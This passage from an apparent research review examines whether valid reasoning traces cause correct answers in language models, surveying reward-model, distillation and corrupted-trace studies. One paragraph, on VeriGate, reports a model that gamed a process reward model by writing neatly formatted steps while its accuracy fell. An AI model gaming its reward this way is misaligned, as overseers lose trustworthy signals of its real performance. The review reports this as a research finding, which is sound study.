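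With majority voting, the model trained on right answers was almost as accurate as the one trained on human solutions, even though more of its traces had errors. When each model wrote one solution, choosing the most likely token at each step, the model trained on right answers got 63.6% of answers right, compared with 58.9% for the other. Evidently, a model's traces can be somewhat less valid without its answers being less accurate.

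But most traces were valid in every condition, so the study doesn't show what happens when most of a model's traces are invalid. Multiplying the rates in the first two rows shows that, of all problems, the outcome-trained model solved about 61% with a valid trace and 15% with a flawed one. For the model trained on human solutions, the figures were 69% and 9%. The two models also differed in more than validity, because one learned from solutions written by people and the other from its own.

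Even the difference in validity is uncertain. If we count only errors that both raters saw, the two reranked models in the third and fourth rows made errors in about four and one of their 200 traces, respectively. Most of the gap comes from traces on which the raters disagreed. They agreed 87% of the time overall, but when most traces have no errors, two raters often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34.

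The flawed traces that Uesato and colleagues print vary in how serious their flaws are. In one, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model calculates 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12 correctly, but also writes that "there are 2 days in a day". A rater marked down another trace for a blank line, though the researchers themselves considered it correct. In a third, about a leaking boat, the model concludes that the boat took on 1.6 litres of water but then gives the right final answer, 16, so it didn't simply copy its last written result.

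### Did flawed traces do any harm?

One design choice came close to testing whether correct steps cause correct answers. When Uesato and colleagues started from the model trained on human solutions, they added each round's new solutions to those from earlier rounds. When they started from the five-example prompt, they discarded the earlier solutions, which had many trace errors that they didn't want the model to imitate. They didn't test keeping those solutions, so we don't know whether imitating the errors would have lowered accuracy.

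One experiment compared two ways of choosing solutions for training, starting from the same prompt. The first kept every solution with a right answer. The second kept the solution to each problem that an outcome-supervised reward model scored highest, whether or not its answer was right. With reranking at test time, the second method had a lower share of wrong answers (13.8% versus 16.6%) and a lower trace error (5.5% versus 12.4%).

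The reward model improved the steps even though it was trained only on final answers. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer. If they are right, training on high-scoring solutions helped because their steps were better.

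This is the study's best evidence that valid traces make better training data, but the two training sets also differed in size, and the reward model may have selected for other qualities, such as clear wording. Direct step labels added little. After the generator was trained on human solutions, further training guided by an outcome-supervised reward model gave 12.7% wrong answers and 3.4% trace error, compared with 12.9% and 3.8% for a process-supervised one.

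Uesato and colleagues expect feedback on steps and feedback on final answers to agree more in maths than elsewhere because "incorrect traces are typically harmful for reaching correct final answers". That is the causal claim at issue here, and they assume it without testing it. They did not train any models on deliberately wrong or irrelevant traces.

### Choosing good solutions

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested how well different reward models could choose among a fixed generator's solutions to the harder competition problems of MATH. They had fine-tuned the generator from GPT-4 for one pass over solutions with right answers, to make it put each step on its own line. They deliberately did no reinforcement learning.

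For process supervision, the researchers hired people to label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly selected solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that had wrong answers. Only 14.2% of the solutions reached the correct answer, though 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct.

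Valmeekam and colleagues are therefore wrong to include this paper among those that did not evaluate trace accuracy, but they are right that it did not explore training a generator on incorrect traces. The reward model was trained on tens of thousands of wrong solutions so that it could detect mistakes, but the generator was never trained on solutions chosen for being wrong or irrelevant.

The process-supervised model scores a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is correct. A solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.405. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions per problem gave the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. The outcome-supervised model did only slightly better than majority voting, and the process-supervised model's lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with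 100 solutions per question, the process-supervised model scored 72.9%, the outcome-supervised one 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which the solutions were the same and only the labels differed. They used their large process-supervised model in place of human labellers. Reward models trained on its labels for each step were best at choosing solutions. Those trained only on whether it judged every step correct came second, and those trained on final-answer checks came last.

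The last two kinds of label differ mainly on solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Treating these solutions as failures made the reward model better at finding right answers. The further gain from step labels fits the researchers' explanation that it helps to know where a solution went wrong.

These results show that correct steps *predict* a correct answer, but not that the generator reaches the answer because of what its steps mean. On one test problem, simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, the generator succeeds in about 0.1% of attempts, or roughly two in 1,860, and the reward model picked out a correct solution. This didn't make the generator more likely to write that solution. In the notation used earlier, selection changes neither p(r | x), the chance of writing a trace, nor p(y | x, r), the chance of an answer given that trace.

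Even if a reward model can select correct answers by checking the steps, those steps may not have caused the answers. If a generator explains its answer only after giving it, the explanation can't have influenced the answer. But a generator that has understood the problem will probably get it right and also explain it well, so a reward model could still choose good answers by checking the explanations. In maths, part of the link between correct steps and correct answers also holds by definition, because a solution with no mistakes, including in its last line, must end in the right answer.

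### Step rewards that don't check the steps

Researchers have to train the generator to find out whether better steps help the generator itself. Human step labels are expensive, and many cheaper methods derive step rewards from final answers.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, trained a reward model only on whether whole solutions were right. The technique comes from Yuan and colleagues' *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, another of the ten works that Valmeekam and colleagues list. The reward for each token is

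β · log [ p₁(token | earlier text) / p₀(token | earlier text) ]

where p₁ is the probability under the reward model, p₀ the probability under a reference model, and β a scaling constant. A token earns a positive reward if learning to tell right solutions from wrong ones has made it more likely.

Adding these rewards improved results on hard maths problems by 6.9% over outcome rewards alone. But nobody had labelled any step as valid, so a false step that often appears in successful solutions could earn a reward. Cui and colleagues point out that some incorrect steps help, for example by ruling out an approach. Their result supports giving more detailed feedback, but it provides little evidence on whether correct steps cause correct answers.

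Another common method labels a step by having a model continue from it many times and checking how often the model reaches the right answer. Fan, Cong and colleagues point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that this measures a step's utility, not its validity.

Their comparison on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, shows that such rewards can be a poor check of the steps. A reward model trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5 out of 100. A published model that used Cui and colleagues' approach with outcome labels scored 34.5, and one trained on labels from continuations scored 28.9. The comparison is rough because the models differ in more than their labels.

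A model can still learn to check steps from outcome labels if it reasons before judging. Fan and colleagues had a small Qwen3 model think through each solution and rewarded it only for correctly judging whether the final answer was right. Its score for finding mistakes rose from 60.3 to 85.2. This agrees with Uesato and colleagues' finding about outcome-supervised reward models. The average rose by only 5.4 points on tasks where an AI agent uses tools and a step's correctness is less predictive of the final outcome.

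### Requiring valid steps as well as right answers

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *PRIME*, a benchmark paper unrelated to Cui and colleagues' method of the same name. They trained two Qwen3 base models with reinforcement learning under two rewards. One required only a correct answer, while the other also required the open model GPT-OSS-120B to judge the derivation sound.

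| Model and test | Right answer only | Right answer and sound derivation |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, average of seven tests | 37.1 | 41.7 |
| 8B, AIME 2024 | 21.0 | 29.6 |
| 14B, average of seven tests | 43.2 | 47.1 |
| 14B, AIME 2024 | 28.9 | 37.1 |
| 14B, SuperGPQA | 41.3 | 31.6 |

The stricter reward raised accuracy on every test except SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where the larger model lost almost ten points. This is better evidence than reranking, because the models themselves changed and the scores count only final answers. It suggests that rewarding right answers reached through bad derivations makes a model less accurate than it could be.

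The reason for the gain is less certain. The judge detected only 45.9% of the lucky guesses in the benchmark, which contains solutions chosen for being hard to check. Having the judge read the derivation may also have stopped it from accepting some wrong answers, in which case the stricter reward was partly a more accurate check of the final answer. The reported results also don't include the validity of the trained models' traces. A third group rewarded only for right answers with *flawed* derivations would have been an informative control.

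The benefit of such a reward should also depend on how common lucky guesses are. Human experts found them in 17% of the responses to a set of college-level science and engineering questions. For example, one response calculated the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for circumference, which gives the same number, 4π. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mismatches between process and outcome are extremely rare on MATH-500, and attributes this to the large number of possible answers. A language model judged those solutions, so some of the difference may come from how closely the checkers read.

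*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes rewards based on a marking scheme for each problem. These rewards reduced "miracle steps", which are sudden jumps to the right answer without a derivation, by 71%. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one verified solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. A verified solution needs valid reasoning as well as a right answer, so this share could rise without any more right answers. But the share of problems with at least one right answer also rose, from 57.9% to 83.9%, as calculated from the gap the paper reports between the two measures.

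### Better step scores without better answers

Step rewards can also rise while accuracy stays flat or falls. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to maximise a process-supervised reward model's scores, with no check of the final answer. The Qwen model scored 31.2% on GSM8K, compared with 71.1% with ordinary outcome rewards. It had learned to produce text that the reward model scored highly, such as neatly numbered steps. A seven-billion-parameter model lost less than a point on the same test.

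The researchers' own method uses step scores only when all of the model's attempts at a problem are wrong, and it reached 72.1% with the smaller model. They then used a different reward model to score the traces on a set of hard problems. The average score was 0.142 for their method and 0.033 for the model trained on step scores alone, yet both models got fewer than 2% of these problems right. The higher-scoring steps didn't produce more right answers, although on problems this hard a model may improve many steps and still fail.

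Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) found in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* that accuracy and the logical validity of the reasoning traces moved in opposite directions. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K and varied how much of the reward came from the steps. They checked whether the traces were logically sound on 45 of the test questions.

| Reward | Right answers (%) | Valid traces (%) |
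|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7 | 22 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1 | 60 |
| Answer only | 53.8 | 40 |

The abstract describes the traces from step-only training as more valid than those from answer-only training, but the paper's results show the reverse. The model trained with step-only rewards was ten points more accurate, but only 10 of its 45 traces (22%) were valid, compared with 18 of 45 (40%) for answer-only training. This would be a striking example of accuracy improving without validity if it held up on a larger sample. However, these counts are small, and the step-only traces were longer, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

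The step reward didn't test only validity either. It compared the model's calculations with those in a reference solution, so the model could also learn from it which calculations to make. An outcome reward doesn't contain that information, and the extra information alone could explain the higher accuracy.

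## Did early distillation studies separate the rationale's content from its presence?

STaR trains a model on rationales it wrote itself, while in *distillation* a small student model learns from a stronger teacher. Starting in 2022, researchers had large models explain their answers in a few sentences and fine-tuned much smaller models on the results. The students often became more accurate than models trained on answers alone. But a rationale gives the student more text to learn from, and may also give it more tokens to compute with at test time. Most of the early studies did not separate these benefits.

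### Before the answer or after it

Let x be the question, r the teacher's rationale and y the answer. When the rationale comes first, training reduces

−log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r)

The student learns to write a rationale and answer from it, and it does the same at test time. When the rationale comes after the answer, training reduces

−log p(y | x) − log p(r | x, y)

where p(y | x) is now the probability of answering y directly. This student gives its answer first and can stop there. It does no more computation before answering than a student trained only on answers, so if it is more accurate, learning to predict r must have improved its weights. The rationale has then worked as a *training signal*. An explanation after the answer in a prompt can't work this way, because prompting leaves the weights unchanged.

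Researchers can also make the rationale a separate task. A tag at the start of the input determines whether the student produces an answer or a rationale. This adds no computation before the answer either.

### Students that write the rationale first

Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, used OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to generate step-by-step rationales for the training questions of twelve tasks. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer and fine-tuned smaller GPT-3 models on them. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the same models on questions and answers alone.

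For the largest student model (6.7 billion parameters), rationales raised accuracy on seven tasks and lowered it on five. Accuracy rose from 33.8% to 64.4% on tracking shuffled objects and from 14.4% to 60.4% on questions about dates. It fell from 76.2% to 56.8% on CommonsenseQA and from 65.2% to 55.0% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts.

The gain on dates comes largely from a weak baseline. When trained on answers alone, the 1.3-billion-parameter student scored 31.5%, twice the larger student's score. T5, an open Google model, scored 80.2% without rationales and 77.5% with them, even though this version had only 60 million parameters. Ho and colleagues suggest that a rationale helps GPT-style models by repeating key information from the question. If so, part of the benefit resembles what later models gain from reading a problem twice.

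Ho and colleagues also ran an early test of flawed rationales. They checked the date rationales by hand and found errors or misleading steps in 47 of the 170 that had reached the right answer. They then trained students on three sets:

| Training set | 1.3B student | 6.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| All 170 rationales | 38.7 | 60.4 |
| The 123 sound ones | 28.8 | 55.0 |
| 123 chosen at random from the 170 | 18.9 | 50.5 |

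When the training sets were the same size, sound rationales worked better, but adding the 47 flawed ones improved results further. Ho and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between quality and quantity. But the flawed rationales also came with 47 more questions and correct answers, which may have helped regardless of the reasoning in between. Training on the 123 sound rationales plus the other 47 questions with only their answers would have tested this. The test set has only 111 questions, and the larger student's scores differ by five or six questions in each comparison.

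In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 on rationales from PaLM 540B. The baseline was again the same student trained only on answers. Training on rationales raised accuracy from 8.1% to 22.0% on GSM8K and from 54.2% to 70.4% on MAWPS. Using a calculator to correct the student's arithmetic raised GSM8K accuracy further, to 38.2%, so the student had a workable plan in many of its traces.

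They showed the teacher the right answer before it wrote each rationale, and removed any rationale that still ended in a wrong answer, so that the student would not learn from bad examples. They did not test whether bad examples harm the student, or try irrelevant rationales. Their closest comparison was between sources of rationales. The student scored 19.9% when trained on GSM8K's own human-written solutions and 18.4% when trained on rationales from GPT-3.

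They report in the text that training on rationales raised StrategyQA accuracy from 68.1% to 72.0%, but according to their table, the 72.0% came from training on the dataset's own reasoning steps. Accuracy was 67.2% after training on PaLM's rationales and 63.8% after training on GPT-3's, both below the baseline. As in the study by Ho and colleagues, training on a teacher's rationales made the student less accurate on these questions.

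In *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023) did train on unfiltered rationales. They sampled 30 per question from a version of GPT-3 and used them to train OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. Besides CommonsenseQA, they used OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, and QuaRel, which asks for comparisons, such as which of two surfaces is rougher.

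| Training data | CommonsenseQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 63.0 | 59.0 | 60.2 |
| Rationales that reach the correct answer | 67.0 | 83.8 | 65.8 |
| Teacher's answers only, some of them wrong | 62.7 | 65.6 | 59.8 |
| All rationales, unfiltered | 60.2 | 73.4 | 44.4 |

Between 34% and 45% of the unfiltered rationales end in a wrong answer, and including them lowered the student's score by 7 to 21 points. A majority vote over 30 attempts recovered much of the loss on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. However, a student that trains on these rationales also trains on the wrong answers that follow them, so either the rationales or the answers could have caused the drop. Li and colleagues would have had to put the correct answer after a wrong rationale to test the reasoning alone.

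In another experiment, they kept only rationales with right answers and selected about five per question, either for diversity or for high likelihood according to the teacher. Five chosen at random often worked as well, and no selection performed nearly as well as the full set. They concluded that the number of rationales was a key factor. None of their filters checked whether the steps were valid.

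### A gain without extra computation

In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a student model, a T5 with 220 million parameters, to produce answers and rationales as separate tasks. The training loss was the answer loss plus a weighted rationale loss, and at test time the student gave only the answer. In two of the four datasets, e-SNLI and ANLI, the task is to judge whether one statement follows from another.

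| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Rationale, then answer | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Separate tasks, rationales from PaLM 540B | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |
| Separate tasks, rationales from a 20B model | 89.1 | 48.2 | 63.3 | 63.0 |

The six-point gain on ANLI can't come from computation at test time, because the student writes nothing before its answer. When the student did write a rationale first, it hardly improved on any of the four datasets. For a model this small, learning from rationales helped more than writing them before answering.

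The experiment doesn't show whether the rationales helped because of their content. A rationale has many more tokens than an answer, so it also gives the student more feedback per question. The smaller teacher's rationales helped less than PaLM's. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that PaLM's were of higher quality, but they left the effect of quality to future work. They did not compare sound rationales with wrong, irrelevant or empty ones.

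### Moving, shuffling and cutting the rationale

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) ran many of the missing controls in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*. They gave the teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, each question with its correct answer, and it generated a rationale of about 36 tokens. They used the same three datasets as Li and colleagues, and their students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. Each cell below gives the three students' accuracies in that order, and the last column averages all nine results.

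| Training target | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1 / 67.8 / 68.5 | 60.2 / 56.8 / 58.2 | 59.1 / 76.8 / 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Rationale before answer | 67.2 / 70.8 / 70.6 | 69.7 / 63.5 / 65.9 | 66.3 / 80.0 / 74.9 | 69.9 |
| Shuffled rationale before answer | 34.6 / 19.4 / 25.8 | 41.6 / 38.8 / 35.2 | 32.9 / 45.3 / 20.5 | 32.7 |
| Rationale after answer | 70.9 / 72.6 / 72.6 | 70.3 / 72.5 / 68.9 | 71.0 / 81.4 / 78.2 | 73.2 |
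| Shuffled rationale after answer | 69.6 / 72.2 / 71.1 | 70.2 / 69.5 / 67.3 | 70.6 / 81.0 / 76.5 | 72.0 |
| 15 key tokens after answer | 71.3 / 74.8 / 73.9 | 74.9 / 71.5 / 68.1 | 71.3 / 82.7 / 79.0 | 74.2 |
| Key tokens, shuffled | 71.2 / 74.2 / 72.9 | 75.0 / 71.3 / 67.3 | 71.5 / 81.8 / 78.9 | 73.8 |
| Words picked by people | not run | not run | 67.1 / 78.4 / 74.8 | |
| 15 words similar to the answer | 63.8 / 67.9 / 69.1 | 60.0 / 56.2 / 58.9 | 59.9 / 75.5 / 72.1 | 64.8 |

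Every student did better with the rationale after the answer than before it, so the whole gain of 8.3 points over answer-only training comes from training. Wadhwa and colleagues also examined GPT-2 layer by layer on questions that all its versions answered correctly, and found that training on rationales made the right answer form earlier. In 80% of these questions, the probability of the right answer passed 0.6 by layer 32 when the model had trained with rationales after the answer, by layer 39 with rationales before it, and by layer 44 with no rationales.

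The comparison is less informative about reasoning at test time. In one printed example, the question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can pitch a baseball faster, and the rationale opens with "The answer is B because". A student that imitates this gives its answer before any reasons, even in the condition where the rationale is placed first.

Shuffling the words of a rationale placed after the answer preserved 86% of the gain. Grammar and logical order therefore contribute little to the training signal on these tasks, though they may contribute something, since the shuffled version scored lower in all nine comparisons, by 1.2 points on average. The paper gives one score per condition, and chance alone moves a score by about two points on a 500-question test like OpenBookQA's.

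Shuffling the rationale sharply reduced accuracy when the rationale came before the answer. On QuaRel, where guessing gets half the answers right, all three students scored below 50%, probably because they often failed to give a usable answer. Wadhwa and colleagues saw this failure when they replaced many of a rationale's words with mask tokens. The students then wrote long runs of masks and often hit the length limit. The drop in accuracy from shuffling may therefore reflect the difficulty of generating scrambled text as much as a need for logical steps.

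To find the key tokens, the researchers estimated how strongly each token in a rationale influenced a trained GPT-2's answer, and kept the top 15. For the baseball question, this left "B because body builders more strength translate throw baseball faster". On average, training on these tokens worked at least as well as training on full rationales. Training on words that people picked as necessary for answering the question produced only about half of the full rationale's gain on QuaRel, so the most useful words for training were not quite the ones people considered important.

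The most revealing control used 15 words similar to the answer. These words lengthened the target and were related to the right option, yet they brought no improvement. The formula for the second arrangement suggests why. A student that can predict r from the chosen option alone can reduce −log p(r | x, y) without learning how that option relates to the question. To predict "strength" and "throw", the student has to connect the bodybuilder to the pitching.

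Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the order, length and coherence of an appended rationale do not matter, but its content may still matter. The shuffled rationale retains much of its semantic content, since a reader can still learn from it that bodybuilders are stronger and that strength helps with throwing. In the terms used earlier, the experiment removed correct steps but kept relevant information.

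They also tested filler, but placed it before the answer. GPT-2 trained with a row of identical placeholder tokens improved as the row grew to about 11 tokens, then levelled off and later declined. It never matched the version trained with rationales. Placing filler before the answer also gives the student extra positions at test time, so a fair comparison with the best condition would put the filler after the answer.

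### Later tests

That control existed by October 2026. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained a 400-million-parameter model to judge whether a user's prompt is safe. In one condition, the model learned to give a one-sentence reason after its verdict, using reasons written by a larger model. In a check of 50 of these reasons, none would have fitted another prompt with the same verdict.

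With LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, the reasons raised accuracy (averaged over safe and unsafe prompts) from 78.7% to 82.7%. A sentence of equal length with no information about the prompt did not raise accuracy. This is evidence that the gain depends on content and not just on a longer target, and it is stronger than evidence from single scores because each condition had at least nine training runs.

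The size of the gain is less certain. Retuning LoRA's learning rate on a sister model raised accuracy by 1.9 points without any reasons, but the researchers did not retune it on the model that wrote reasons. With full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, reasons added only 1.3 points, and the confidence interval just included zero. Both versions gained much more on unfamiliar data. On WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic prompts that includes disguised harmful requests, accuracy rose from 55.7% to 69.0% with LoRA and from 57.7% to 68.7% with full fine-tuning.

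In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) replicated only part of the earlier pattern. They trained Qwen models on Chinese tasks such as identifying a text's topic or its author's stance. The table gives average accuracy on five tasks.

| Training | 0.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
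| Rationale before answer | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Rationale after answer | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Separate tasks, loss averaged over all tokens | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Separate tasks, separate averages | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Putting the rationale after the answer was again better than putting it before, but both were worse than using no rationale. Shi and colleagues argue that long rationales leave the answer with too little weight in the training loss. If an answer has 2 tokens and its rationale 98, the answer accounts for 2% of a loss averaged over all tokens. Averaging the answer and rationale losses separately and then adding them, much as Hsieh and colleagues did, gives the two equal weight. Only this method beat answer-only training at every size.

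Crowding out can't be the full explanation, because Alderete and colleagues' model improved even though its verdict was one word in a target of about 37 tokens. The tasks may also matter. Shi and colleagues point out that a reader can often solve their tasks by finding the key part of the text, so a model may learn less from a rationale. They did not damage any rationales, so their results concern how to use good ones.

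Putting the rationale after the answer also has limits on problems that take several steps. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*, found that answering first protects the answer from mistakes in the rationale, but warn that the student may lose the ability to analyse complex questions. They therefore trained a component to decide for each question whether the student should reason first. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) similarly reports that training with rationales improved accuracy by more than 40% on all four maths datasets but reduced it on most of the other tasks. Wadhwa and colleagues tested no maths, so we can't tell from their results with shuffled words whether a student could learn multi-step arithmetic from scrambled solutions.

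Shuffling also leaves every rationale paired with its own question. According to Alderete and colleagues, Martinelli and colleagues reassigned rationales to other questions in a 2026 preprint and found that students learned less from them than from coherent ones. This suggests that question-specific information matters. But those rationales came before the answer, so students also had to write one at test time, and the loss could have arisen then or during training.

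## What happens when pretrained models are trained on wrong or corrupted traces?

Early distillation studies used rationales a few sentences long. By 2025, developers were fine-tuning models on traces thousands of tokens long, in which a reasoning model tries an approach, backtracks and checks its result. Verifying every line of such a trace is hard, so developers often check only the final answer. Several research teams have since fine-tuned pretrained models on long traces that they deliberately corrupted or that already contained errors.

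### Random digits and misplaced steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model that already wrote short solutions to maths problems, on 4,618 correct solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. Each solution has a long block of thoughts, followed by a block that explains the answer step by step. The researchers also made several altered versions of this training set and trained a fresh copy of the model on each. They trained another copy on an equal number of traces in which QwQ had reached a wrong answer.

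The table gives selected results, with the average over four maths tests and the score on the hardest of them.

| Training traces | Average | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2 | 16.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 | 40.0 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 30.0 |
| "Wait" and similar cues removed | 63.0 | 33.3 |
| 50% of digits randomised | 64.2 | 36.7 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 | 30.0 |
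| All digits randomised | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 23.3 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | 13.3 |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5 | 10.0 |

Training on correct traces raised the original model's average score from 54.2 by 12.1 points, and training on traces with wrong answers gave about 73% as large a gain. The paper's table lists the original average as 56.7, but the model's four scores average 54.2, which is also the figure in the text.

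Small differences in this table may be due to chance. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more right answer there raises the four-test average by 0.8 points. Removing 20% of the cues gave an average of 62.3, removing 50% gave 65.9, and removing all of them gave 63.0. The cues can't easily explain why the average rose and then fell, so the 3.2-point loss from training on wrong answers may also be due to chance.

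A trace that ends in a wrong answer can still contain many correct steps. In Lightman and colleagues' dataset, for example, most steps were correct even though most solutions failed. The wrong-answer condition therefore tests whether a training trace has to end correctly, but not whether most of its steps have to be right.

A model could still learn the original digits from traces in which 70% of the digits are randomised, even though these traces contain statements such as "1+1=3". If each randomised digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, one in ten comes out unchanged, so the original digit appears in 37% of places and each particular wrong digit in only 7%. A model that learns these odds and always picks the most likely digit would write the original one every time. When all the digits are random, every digit has the same 10% chance, so the model can't learn which one belongs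 there. This would explain why accuracy hardly changes up to 70% and then collapses.

The model's scores fit this explanation. After training on traces in which 70% of the digits were random, it got 85.6% of MATH-500 problems right, which would be impossible if most digits in its answers were wrong. Like the models that Wang and colleagues prompted with invalid examples, it evidently did not copy all the errors it had seen. Li and colleagues measured the length of the trained models' traces and counted the cue words in them, but did not report how many steps were correct.

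### Is it structure or content?

The paper's full title ends with "Structure, not content, is what matters!" Li and colleagues use "structure" to mean the logical connections between steps. To disrupt these connections, they had another model split each block of thoughts into steps wherever there was backtracking, self-checking or a change of direction. They then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from correct solutions to other problems.

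Replacing steps changed the content of the traces as well as their structure, since a geometry solution could now contain steps from a combinatorics problem. Shuffling also breaks the connections between steps, but every step still concerns the right problem. The model trained on shuffled steps scored about 11.5 points higher than the one trained on replaced steps, a difference nearly as large as the whole gain from correct traces. Much of this difference is probably due to the steps' relevance to the problem, though part of it may arise because steps from different problems fit together even less well than shuffled ones.

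The title is therefore right only if "content" means details such as individual digits, cue words and the final answer. What the steps are about matters a great deal, and their order matters too. Shuffling the steps removed about 84% of the gain, and what a reader can learn from a solution depends partly on the order of its steps.

Response lengths are further evidence that more tokens are not enough. On AIME 2024, the model trained on shuffled steps wrote 18,054 tokens per problem, compared with 13,088 after training on correct traces, yet it solved far fewer problems. More than 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. The model trained on replaced steps averaged between 5,100 and 5,500 tokens on each of the four tests, although harder tests normally drew much longer responses.

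All three step-level changes left the solution block intact, so even the most damaged traces ended with a correct explanation of the right problem. When trained on only this explanation, with all the thoughts deleted, the model wrote about 480 to 620 tokens per problem and scored lower than the original model, which had never seen the training set. Training on the short solutions published with the problems gave an even lower average score of 43.8. Training on relevant worked solutions can therefore lower a model's accuracy if it replaces the model's usual way of reasoning with a less effective one.

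Valmeekam and colleagues are therefore wrong to list this paper among those that did not include incorrect or irrelevant traces, because Li and colleagues trained models on wrong answers, wrong digits and steps from unrelated problems. Their point about trace accuracy is better supported, since Li and colleagues checked only final answers.

### Wrong traces with right answers

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), from the same group as Valmeekam and colleagues, used short traces that a program can check. One question lists Morus Hasratyan's jobs with their dates and asks where else he worked while at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A correct trace names the relation between the two periods ("during") and quotes the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace has the wrong relation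 and the wrong fact, but is still followed by the right answer.

They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, on three datasets. CoTemp QA contains questions like the one above about overlapping periods, MARCO has real search queries with web passages, and bAbI has very simple stories. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Dataset and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
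|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA, Qwen | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA, Llama | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| MARCO, Qwen | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on incorrect traces gave the best results on CoTemp QA, training on correct traces was best on MARCO, and training without traces was best on bAbI. But on CoTemp QA, a larger student, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 82.9% when trained on answers only, 82.0% with correct traces and 79.3% with incorrect ones.

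These results refute the idea that correct traces always make a model more accurate. They are much less useful for explaining why traces help, because correct traces clearly beat answer-only training in just one of the seven comparisons, Qwen on MARCO. Incorrect traces preserved 74% of the gain in that case, but the baseline is suspiciously low. Qwen scored 3.4% after training on answers alone, while the smaller Llama scored 33.4%, so Qwen's problem may have been the form of its answers.

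It is also unclear how wrong the students' own traces were. On CoTemp QA, Qwen trained on incorrect traces named the right relation only 20% of the time, but by the paper's measure it retrieved the right fact 57% of the time. On MARCO, both models scored higher on this measure after training on wrong facts than after training on right ones (52.5% against 40.6% for Qwen, 43.9% against 21.4% for Llama). Either the measure is too lenient or many of these traces contained useful information. bAbI is the only dataset where the models trained on incorrect traces never retrieved the right facts, and Qwen still answered 95% of the questions there correctly.

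Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether correct traces and correct answers go together in the models trained on incorrect traces. They found no significant link and concluded that the two are independent. But failing to find a link doesn't prove that none exists, and one model's test statistic was fairly close to the usual threshold for significance (2.93, compared with 3.84). These models were also trained on examples that always paired a wrong trace with a right answer. Such training should produce a weak link, so the result is little evidence about models trained on sound reasoning.

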